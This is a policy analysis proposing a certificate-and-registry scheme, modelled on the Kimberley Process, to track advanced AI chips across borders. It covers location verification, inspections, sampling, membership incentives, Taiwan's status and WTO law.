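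### 512 chips from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 64 servers, each with eight H200 chips, to a distributor in Malaysia. Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand all belong to the scheme. Taiwan issues certificate TW-1 for 512 chips, with a combined total processing performance of about 8.1 million. Malaysian customs checks the seals, counts the crates and sends Taiwan a receipt.

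The distributor then sells 40 servers to Buyer A and 24 to Buyer B. The Kimberley Process requires no certificate for domestic sales, but here the trail would end if Malaysia did not record those sales. So Malaysia cancels TW-1 and issues two new certificates. A few months later Buyer B sells eight of its servers to a company in Thailand, and Malaysia replaces B's certificate as well.

| Certificate | Chips | Servers | Holder | Status at the end |
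|---|---|---|---|---|
| TW-1 | 512 | 64 | Distributor, Malaysia | Cancelled |
| MY-1 | 320 | 40 | Buyer A, Malaysia | Live |
| MY-2 | 192 | 24 | Buyer B, Malaysia | Cancelled |
| MY-3 | 128 | 16 | Buyer B, Malaysia | Live |
| MY-4 | 64 | 8 | Importer, Thailand | Live |

The live certificates cover 320 + 128 + 64 = 512 chips, the number that left Taiwan. The cancellations matter as much as the new certificates, because if Malaysia left TW-1 live, the distributor could use it again to make 512 smuggled chips look legitimate.

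Matching totals are not enough, however, because every chip on the old certificate must appear on exactly one of the new ones. Suppose MY-1 and MY-2 list 320 and 192 chips, but ten chips appear on both. The total is still 512, but ten chips from TW-1 are now on neither list, and the distributor can sell them without anyone noticing. A computer can check for this instantly, but only because each chip can be identified individually, unlike the diamonds in a mixed parcel.

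Suppose Thailand never sends a receipt for MY-4. Malaysia knows that 64 chips left, but it can't tell whether they disappeared on the way or arrived at an office that is slow with its paperwork. A single missing receipt justifies a phone call. But if Thailand is regularly late, Malaysian officials will probably stop calling, and a smuggler will be able to divert a shipment without the missing receipt standing out.

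Malaysia could also fail to report the split. Taiwan's records would then still show all 512 chips with the distributor, and Thailand would receive a certificate replacing one it has no record of. Thailand should refuse the shipment until Malaysia explains. If it lets the servers in anyway, the 64 chips will be counted twice, once in Malaysia and once in Thailand.

An official who falsely confirms a delivery causes more trouble than one who confirms it late. If an official in Thailand confirms the arrival of servers that actually went to China, every list and total will match. The Kimberley Process had this problem when officials in Cameroon certified smuggled diamonds. Better paperwork can't solve it, so someone has to check the chips themselves.

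In this example, American law would probably apply at every step. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 licence rule covers sales within Malaysia as well as shipments to it. Unless Buyer A qualified as American-owned, the distributor would need the US government's permission to sell to it, even if the servers only moved across Kuala Lumpur. A certificate would let the Malaysian government keep its own record of the sale.

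### Registries

The cancellations and new certificates are easiest to manage in a central chip registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and six included tracking of chip production. The one without such a registry, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), still proposes a global register of the supply of computing power, a chain of custody for chips and location checks after sale.

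The Council of the European Union's diamond regulation offers a modest precedent. It defines a "certified stock" as rough diamonds for which a member state supervises the location, volume and value, and any changes to them. A chip registry would do much the same, but for individual chips instead of totals.

A registry could start with new chips as they leave the packaging plant, but existing chips would be harder to add. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had identified the buildings housing just 15 percent of them, though it was looking only for large sites. Governments could require owners to declare the rest, but smugglers would have a strong incentive not to comply.

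Searching for hidden data centres would not make up for a poor registry. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The 512 chips in the example need perhaps a twentieth of that and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart also prefer to track chips from the factory, both because the supply chain is narrow there and because many small sites might be used together for one AI model.

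The registry would need to cover re-exports, which a purely American one is likely to miss in some cases. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a central registry, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. A certificate scheme would make reporting re-exports a condition of membership.

### Which checks work?

Even a complete registry only records where owners say their chips are. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check whether the chips are there, and think BIS could introduce all of them within about a year.

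| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Similar checks exist | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Similar checks exist | Fake video |
| Video tour under an auditor's direction | Medium | Similar checks exist | Fake video |
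| Random return requests | High | No | Needs a registry and trained staff |
| Location verification by timing | High | No | Can't see chips in transit or storage |

A "low" rating means that a moderately well-resourced adversary could defeat the method when it is used alone. By this standard, a chip certificate without any of the other checks would do little more than record exporters' claims. Avellar and Grunewald still consider document checks useful for flagging problems.

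The "high" ratings may be too generous. They come from the researchers' judgement rather than trials. A method should get "medium" if a sophisticated adversary has a way around it, and Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe possible ways around location verification. But the researchers recommend combining methods, and a combination is harder to beat than any single method.

### Location verification

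A chip that can prove its identity can also help show roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means the chip is within about 100t kilometres of the server.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or on a slow connection across town. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. More servers near chips' declared locations would make clear results more common.

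Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, even the higher annual figure would buy only about 400 chips. Researchers have already tried a basic version of the system on Nvidia's H100.

Nvidia has been developing its own location-checking software, which data-centre operators would install themselves. It estimates a chip's location about as well as other internet-based services do, according to The Standard. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the location check would be optional. That might suit an honest company that wants an inventory of its machines, but smugglers would leave it off, so a certificate scheme would have to make the check compulsory for every chip listed on a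 certificate.

Some owners will try to evade the check. A skilled adversary might distort the timings or compromise the servers that measure them. The simplest way to evade it is to disconnect the chips, but Burga points out that when a chip stops confirming its location, that is itself a warning sign. BIS could then concentrate on those chips. This works only if honest owners rarely disconnect theirs without explanation, so they would need to report repairs and planned shutdowns in advance.

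Timing checks also can't locate a chip that has no power or network connection, so they can't track the 64 servers on their way from Taiwan to Malaysia or in the distributor's warehouse. Certificates are most useful during the journey, which the seals, expiry date and receipt all cover. But after the servers leave customs, neither the papers nor the timing checks cover them until someone switches them on and connects them. A scheme could shorten this gap by giving buyers a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to connect their chips or show them to an inspector.

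### Inspections and return requests

One early inspection is not enough to keep a certificate tied to its chips. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After fooling inspectors, the smuggler shipped the chips to China. An inspector who used attestation during the visit would have found 2,400 genuine chips at the location in the papers, so only later checks could have revealed that they had gone.

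Video would make repeat inspections cheaper. An auditor could watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack. Because software can now generate convincing live video, Avellar and Grunewald suggest unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just chosen. They also suggest pointing the fixed cameras at one another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another.

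They also propose that BIS pick some of an owner's chips at random from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them by an established courier to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

This would save inspectors a journey, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it held the chip. But embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Returns may also be more awkward with newer equipment, because several chips share a circuit board in some of Nvidia's latest systems, and an owner would have to remove all of them to return one. In a scheme with many members, it would be more natural to send chips to the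 local authority than to an American embassy.

Owners will sometimes say that a requested chip has just failed. If an owner says this about one in ten of the requested chips, an inspector should visit, because that is more than 20 times the share of chips that the supercomputing centre replaces in a whole year.

### How many chips to request

A small random sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share d of the chips is missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 1 − d chance of being present. The chance that all n chips in a sample are present is about (1 − d)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

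If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 20 requests have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and 100 requests have a more than 99 percent chance. The requests can also be spread over time. If the same 5 percent stay missing, five requests a month have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within a year.

The number of requests needed depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, d. The total number of chips makes little difference unless it is small. A 95 percent chance of detection takes about 3/d requests, which is about 60 if 5 percent of the chips are missing, 300 if 1 percent are missing and 3,000 if one in a thousand is missing.

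So inspectors should sample each buyer separately rather than draw one sample from a whole country. Suppose Malaysia has a million chips and one buyer with 2,000 has sent half of them to China. Only 0.1 percent of the country's chips are missing, so finding one in a national sample would take about 3,000 requests. Five requests to that buyer would have a 97 percent chance of finding one.

The calculation assumes that owners can't predict the requests and that a missing chip can't pass as present. Physical checks also become impractical for small buyers. Buyer A has 320 chips, and few companies would tolerate a request for 100 of them. Electronic checks are better for them because software can request attestation from every connected chip and time its reply. Inspectors can then save physical checks for chips that don't respond or give odd results.

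### Who would issue and audit the certificates?

Each member would presumably choose an office to issue certificates, as Kimberley members do. Taiwan's office would have the most work because most of the chips start there. It could sign certificates automatically when the manufacturer's list, the buyer's details and any export licence matched, and send doubtful cases to an official.

Checking is the harder job, and BIS is poorly equipped for it. Grunewald notes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that the agency has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Worldwide, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on users of all kinds of controlled goods. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to be enough.

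BIS also has trouble keeping track of the checks it orders. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open, including 23 that its officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

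BIS lost track of 99 checks in five years because its computer system could not alert officials when a check was overdue, so they had to open each record by hand. The audit did not cover AI chips in Malaysia, and BIS has accepted its recommendations. But without better software, BIS could not follow up thousands of missing receipts.

In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS made 174 such checks on about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong. This low rate is less alarming than it seems because the 1.8 million covers all exports, most of which were presumably harmless. Checking AI chips is a much smaller job because a few buyers own so many of them.

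Grunewald describes a system in which private auditors would do much of the work. BIS would accredit the firms and approve their plans, and importers would have to hire an accredited firm. Accounting firms, product-testing companies or manufacturers could apply. For a million chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

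That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit by someone skilled enough to recognise a staged data centre, although Grunewald treats it as an upper limit. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 0.05 percent of the purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the programme.

The auditors' independence is a bigger worry than their fees. An importer who chooses and pays an auditor will prefer one who finds nothing, and prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could penalise a firm that failed to follow its approved plan, but it would have to discover the failure first. The scheme would be safer if it collected a fee from importers and assigned the auditors itself. BIS or another member's authority could then repeat a few of the inspections without warning.

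### Privacy, security and burden

Location checks can be less intrusive than they sound. Burga says that timing reveals only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across, and nothing about what the chip is doing. A registry holds much more sensitive information, because it lists how many chips each company owns and at which address. That would interest competitors and foreign spies.

Members could reduce this risk by dividing the information. The shared registry might hold only a chip's identity, its current certificate number and the country it is in, while each government kept the names and addresses of chip owners in its own country. The Thai authorities could read on the certificate who had sold them 64 chips, but they would not see Buyer A's purchases. However, a dishonest government could more easily hide what was happening inside its borders.

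CNAS notes a precedent for the security objection in the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. Buyers might fear that a chip with compulsory tracking would contain a similar back door, or a switch that let Washington turn the chip off. CNAS replies that a well-designed mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door. Outlook Business reports that Nvidia insists its software is not a "kill switch".

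Foreign buyers may want more than an assurance. Attestation and timing need only a small program that answers a message, so Nvidia could let independent experts from several member countries inspect it. Any program that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, but data centres already run many such programs.

According to Newsroom America, Nvidia gave a private assurance that it could track its chips, but never put it in writing. That assurance counts against the industry's public doubts about the burden. The estimated costs of location checks and audits are tiny compared with the price of the chips. A small reseller would probably notice the paperwork more than the cost, because every sale would need a new certificate. If each approval took days, resellers would have a reason to avoid the scheme, as Central African diamond exporters did when legal shipments took months.

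### Would a registry be enough?

If every member promptly updated a shared registry, customs officers could scan a crate and look up its contents. A separate certificate would then add little, because it would only be a signed copy of a registry entry. It would still be useful during a network outage or as evidence in court.

The United States could also do much of the tracking without other governments. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department chooses location verification, chips in Malaysia could report their approximate location without any Malaysian official taking part. This would catch many diversions that a certificate would miss, including cases where servers disappear months after a genuine receipt.

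But it would not show who bought the chips from the distributor or which servers were still in a warehouse. Malaysia is in a better position to find out, and it is more likely to help if it gets something in return, such as matching information from Taiwan and Thailand. A certificate scheme would require all three to report by a deadline. Members that didn't trust one another with a shared registry could still exchange certificates for the shipments between them.

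The agreement to report and confirm each transfer is useful, but the certificate document adds little. If members can fund only one system, they should build the registry and use a signed entry in it as the certificate.

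## Which countries would have to join, and would they?

A chip certificate needs the governments of both the exporting and importing countries to take part, and a ban on selling to non-members works only if everyone who sells the best chips respects it. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together impose such a ban. Tracking the chips after the first sale would require perhaps a dozen more members. Countries that only buy chips would probably join once the producers had, because they could not get any otherwise. The producers would be harder to persuade. Taiwan is the most awkward case because it makes most of the chips but few governments recognise it as a state.

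### The smallest useful membership

The United States could almost impose the ban alone under its own law. Its export rules already cover chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology, so it could forbid sales of Nvidia's chips to any country. But it would rely on other governments to monitor what leaves their factories and ports, and they would have little reason to help enforce a rule they had never accepted.

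The illustrative table below shows what would happen if the places that do each job stayed outside.

| Part of the trade | Main places | If they stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | The ban would miss the chips that matter most |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan, with South Korea a distant second | Nobody could issue a reliable first certificate |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | A non-member could buy memory for chips of its own |
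| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | A non-member could equip its own factories |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States, South-East Asia | Members would have to move the work |
| Resale and hosting | Singapore, Malaysia, the Gulf states, India, Europe | They would get no new chips, but could sell the ones they had |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) names the same five producers and argues that an agreement needs only their active participation. He compares chips with the civilian goods that governments control because they are useful for nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

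The Netherlands and Japan sell chipmaking machines and materials rather than AI chips, so a certificate scheme could start without them. Their absence would weaken the scheme later, as non-members used the machines to build their own chip factories. The Netherlands might join through the EU, as it did for diamonds.

Under a membership embargo, a shipping hub that joins but enforces the rules carelessly does more damage than one that stays out. If Thailand stays out, for example, members' exporters can't sell to anyone there, so a smuggler gains nothing by setting up a Thai shell company. If Thailand joins but never checks its buyers, the same shell company can order servers with a valid certificate. A scheme should therefore be stricter about admitting hubs than about admitting countries that nobody ships through.

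Leaving out hubs such as Malaysia would be expensive, though, because American cloud companies could not add chips to their data centres there. Members would probably want to include the five countries BIS singled out for licences in November 2026, along with India, Britain, the rest of the EU, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That is still far fewer than the 60 members of the Kimberley Process.

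### Taiwan

Taiwan takes part in the diamond trade without belonging to the diamond scheme. It has followed the scheme's rules since 2003, but China opposed its membership, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan granted observer status in diamond initiative* (2007). For several years its officials could attend the annual plenary only as members of the World Diamond Council, the industry body. Taiwan became an observer in 2007 with help from the EU, which chaired the scheme that year. A Taiwanese trade official argued at the time that Taiwan and China already sat together in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and could do the same in the diamond scheme.

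The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) includes China but not Taiwan. According to a note below the list, Taiwan's diamond trade, under the name "Chinese Taipei", also meets the scheme's basic standards.

Members use their own laws to let Taiwan trade under the Kimberley Process. The Council of the European Union's definition of a participant can include any WTO member or "separate customs territory", and its list of participants has a separate entry for Taiwan. The State Department's *List of Participating Countries and Entities in the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2025) includes "Taipei" because American law also lets a customs territory count as a participant. A dealer in Taipei can therefore send rough diamonds to Antwerp with a certificate that Belgian officials will accept.

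This clever arrangement suits a place that trades few rough diamonds, but it would work much less well for chips. Taiwan would issue the first certificate for most of the world's AI chips. It would also have to give up whatever sales the members decided to ban, with no say in the decision, so its government might reasonably refuse.

The obvious way to include Taiwan is to admit customs territories as full members, as the WTO does. Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002, a few weeks after China, under a name that avoids calling it a country. Alternatively, customs or export-control agencies could sign the agreement instead of governments. The Kimberley Process has no treaty, and a chip scheme without one would have the same freedom to decide who can join.

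If China were a member, it would have to tolerate either solution, and under a consensus rule it could refuse. If it were outside, it could not veto Taiwan's place, but it could threaten Taiwan, or press Malaysia and others not to sign anything Taiwan had signed. Changing the agreement's wording would not remove that problem. The United States could avoid it by leaving Taiwan out and relying on US jurisdiction over TSMC's chips, but then Taiwanese officials would have no duty to send or check certificates.

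### What the nearest proposals ask of members

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. A new international AI agency would set safety and security rules for the largest AI projects. Members would follow those rules and track their chips. A state that failed the agency's checks could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips until it complied.

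Belfield would introduce the scheme in four stages. The first is a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second is audits, the third is security features on the chips, and in the fourth, members withhold chips from outsiders. That order seems right, because members would have records before they had to refuse anyone chips. He also argues that a country couldn't avoid the ban by stockpiling, because each generation of chips goes out of date so quickly.

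Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to quite small companies.

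Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. To attract members, the coalition would offer security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses. If that failed, it could impose economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

The notes to a similar draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the right to buy and own chips as an incentive to join. They are more cautious about chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. The factories would keep producing chips for years, whereas imported chips would soon be out of date. A certificate scheme faces the same risk, so it should probably not promise members free trade in the machines.

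Banning exports to outsiders is a less common idea than tracking chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only three include export controls on AI chips. Just one, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict outsiders' remote access to chips in member countries.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions rather than shipments. An international organisation would check whether a state's laws and enforcement met agreed standards, much as the UN's aviation agency reviews how well governments oversee their airlines. Members could then refuse goods produced with the help of AI in uncertified states, and stop exporting specialised chips to those states. The import ban would affect even a country that made all its own chips, as long as it wanted to sell abroad. But customs officers would find it very hard to tell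 which goods AI had helped to produce.

The United States has built a grouping for the AI supply chain called Pax Silica. It had more than 20 supporters by June 2026, when Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed up, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Its Pax Pass platform is meant to help valuable AI goods move between partners. This sounds a little like a certificate, but its purpose is to speed up shipments.

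In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. Their declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama has been proposed, and a $250 million fund is planned, but it is still unclear who will pay for these commitments and monitor them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

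| Proposal | What members must do | What outsiders lose | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Follow common safety rules and track chips | Large quantities of the best chips | Probably outside |
| Agreement against premature superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Limit AI training and research, and put chips in monitored buildings | Chips and chipmaking machines | Joint leader |
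| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | Meet common standards and accept reviews | Some export markets, and possibly chips | Could apply |
| Pax Silica | Cooperate on supply chains | Nothing automatic | Outside |

Of the four, only Pax Silica has governments as members, but it lacks the embargo that the other three include. Pax Silica would be a natural place to test certificates, since its members could start by exchanging receipts for shipments among themselves.

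### With China or against it?

China is a member of the Kimberley Process, as are Russia and nearly every other country that mines diamonds. A chip scheme that admitted China on the same terms would let other members sell China as many chips as it wanted. That would conflict with current American policy, which is to limit China's access to the best chips.

So a scheme that included China would need a different purpose. It might enforce limits on AI training that both powers had accepted, or keep chips away from terrorists and sanctioned states. Exclusion would then be a severe penalty, because anyone left outside could buy from neither American nor Chinese suppliers. But each power would need to trust the other's reports about its data centres, and a certificate signed by a Chinese official would not by itself reassure the United States.

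Scher and colleagues think an agreement to halt dangerous AI development has to include both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

Belfield expects the agreement to include American allies but not China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fear of espionage. He answers the objection that it would antagonise China by arguing that existing controls cut China off completely, while his agreement would offer it a way back in. That comparison is weaker now that the United States considers licences for H200 sales to China, because a strict embargo might leave China with fewer chips than American law does.

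A scheme aimed at China would also be harder to sustain. Members would give up sales to a very large customer, and resellers would know that Chinese buyers would pay extra. China also makes its own AI chips and could offer them to other excluded countries.

A chip scheme could start without China and let it join later. Like the Kimberley Process, the scheme could accept any applicant that passed its published tests. But members would have to be willing to admit China if it passed. Otherwise the scheme would be an ordinary export control with extra paperwork, and other non-members might doubt that passing the tests would get them in.

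### Why a trade ban can attract members

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why countries join some treaties in a rush. In some agreements, each country would rather let the others bear the cost, but a ban on trade with outsiders can reverse that preference. When few countries have joined, an outsider loses little because it can still trade with most of the world. As membership grows, it loses more of its trading partners, and past a tipping point it is better off joining.

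A simple illustration, much cruder than Barrett's analysis, shows where that point might be. Suppose a country gains L a year from buying AI chips, members control a share s of the supply, and complying with the scheme costs c a year. Outside, the country loses the members' share, worth Ls. Inside, it pays c and also loses the chips it could have bought from non-members, worth L(1 − s). It should join if

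c + L(1 − s) < Ls, or s > ½ + c/(2L).

If chips are worth $10 billion a year to a country and compliance costs $1 billion, the country should join once members control more than 55 percent of the chip supply. Joining would be a mistake if they controlled only half. If they controlled 90 percent, the country should join even if compliance cost up to $8 billion.

The Kimberley Process had to recruit dozens of countries to control that much of the diamond trade. A chip scheme could control as much of the chip trade with only the five producers, so most buyers would gain more by joining than by staying out from the first day. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would probably join, though reluctantly. Malaysia wants to host data centres and has no other source of comparable chips. The United Arab Emirates has already removed Huawei equipment and accepted American security conditions to get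 chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

Countries that need few chips have a small L and might not join. That would do little harm, since non-members can't legally receive the chips. A country with good chips of its own is a more serious exception, because its s is lower.

The formula also covers sellers if s is the share of a seller's sales that go to members. Suppose South Korean memory makers sold 80 percent of their output to members. South Korea would lose the other 20 percent of sales by joining, but would lose 80 percent if it stayed out and members stopped buying from it.

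The threat of exclusion would not give the first countries a reason to join. Without the United States and Taiwan, members would have no supply to withhold, so neither country would face exclusion by waiting. Barrett points to a partial remedy, a clause under which the agreement takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. South Korea could then sign without fear of giving up customers while its competitors kept theirs. For chips, the agreement might take effect once its members make 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 90 percent of its advanced AI processors.

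### The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The best evidence for Barrett's argument is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Parties banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

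The Montreal Protocol had about 30 parties when it took effect in 1989. It now has 198, including every country and the EU. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, the year before parties began to refuse such products from non-parties. Because almost every country joined, parties hardly ever had to use the ban.

Countries also had other reasons to join. Rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change, with extra money set aside in case China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, and scientists had shown that the damage was severe. The American government calculated that cutting the chemicals would be worth far more than it cost even if no other country did the same. Since all this happened within a few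 years, we can't tell from membership figures alone how much the trade ban contributed.

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members probably mattered most to countries like South Korea, which exported the affected goods and had other reasons to hesitate about joining. A chip scheme would have some of the same appeal. But it would have no equivalent to the substitutes that let countries give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, so a member that wanted to sell chips to a banned buyer would lose the sale.

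The protocol also let parties trade with a non-party that had shown it complied with the rules. A chip scheme could copy that clause. It would give Taiwan a second-best way to take part if politics kept it from joining, and would suit any other government willing to follow the rules without signing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1997, and from 2000 it banned trade with non-parties in a list of chemicals that can be turned into weapons but also have some industrial uses. Another list covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, and to sell these to a non-party, exporters need only a certificate from its government stating their intended use. Most ordinary chemicals are on neither list.

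The prospect of these restrictions helped persuade the United States to join. Its chemical industry warned that companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the Senate did not ratify, and the Senate approved ratification days before the convention took effect. By 2018 the convention had 193 parties.

Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for security reasons, and the trade they lost was small by comparison. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country, and international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The convention's trade restrictions seem to have been good at attracting countries with large chemical industries and no wish for chemical weapons, but they did little to persuade the governments that other countries were worried about.

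A chip ban would hurt countries that stayed out, because AI chips have enormous civilian value and the best ones have few substitutes. Malaysia would probably join to keep its data centres, but a government that saw advanced AI as essential to its survival might stay out and accept losing access to the chips.

### Would a ban break trade law?

WTO rules don't let a government refuse goods from one member that it accepts from another, as the jewellery magazine JCK explained in 2003 when discussing diamonds. A government also generally can't ban imports or exports, or apply the bans it is allowed in a discriminatory way. A ban on trade with countries outside the scheme appears to break all of these rules when applied to a WTO member.

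Eleven countries therefore asked for a waiver, which suspends an obligation for a limited time. Rediff (2003) reports that they wanted "legal certainty" for their diamond rules. The U.S. Congress (2003) delayed its own diamond law until either a WTO waiver or a UN Security Council decision was in place.

WTO members have renewed the waiver every six years. The current one, adopted on 16 December 2024, runs until 31 December 2030, according to the WTO's *Annual Report*. It lists 21 members, counting the EU as one. They include the United States, Russia and India but not China, even though China belongs to the Kimberley Process. Some governments may think they can defend their restrictions well enough without the waiver. Hong Kong justifies its diamond restrictions with both the waiver and the general exceptions in trade law, which cover matters such as public morals and human health (WTO's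 *Hong Kong, China #5126 (v.1)*).

A chip scheme could ask the WTO for a waiver too. The rules require approval from three-quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, but in practice they decide by consensus. The request would have a fair chance if both the United States and China supported the scheme, but not if the scheme were aimed at China, which could object and would find other countries to join it because they feared being excluded.

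That scheme would have to rely on the security exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a government do what it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government alone decides when the exception applies, but WTO panels have rejected that view. In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022, another panel rejected the American use of the exception to defend steel and aluminium tariffs.

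Advanced chips are much more closely tied to military power than ordinary steel is, so a ban on selling them to China would be easier to defend. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. Even a ruling against Washington might change little, because a losing government can block the result by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019.

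The exception is harder to apply to countries that aren't hostile to any member. If Brazil declined to join, members could hardly claim an emergency in their relations with it. They would have to argue that chips sold there might end up supplying a hostile army, and evidence of diversion would make that argument more convincing. Exempting non-members that kept equivalent records would help here too, because members could then say they were excluding countries for poor controls rather than for refusing to sign.

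Trade law probably would not stop a chip ban, but the risk of a dispute might deter smaller countries from joining, as they have more to fear from retaliation than the United States does.

### The case against joining

A government might object first to foreigners inspecting its data centres. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a draft American rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026. Buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed Washington's approval before applying for an export licence, and American officials might have inspected buildings and operating logs. For projects of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to make a "matching investment" in American AI. The commentary warns that such data centres would become something like American enclaves.

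A Chinese university has an obvious interest in making this argument, but American critics made a similar one. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, worried that the rule's global reach was meant to give Washington leverage over allies.

A Kimberley-style scheme could meet much of this objection, since Malaysian officials would issue Malaysia's certificates and inspect its data centres. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025) praises that approach and calls for full respect for state sovereignty. However, a smuggler may find it easier to influence a corrupt local official than a foreign inspector. Pairing an inspector from the host country with one from another member might be an acceptable compromise.

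Governments also worry about depending on Washington. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". A government that planned its data centres around one set of rules could face different rules within a year.

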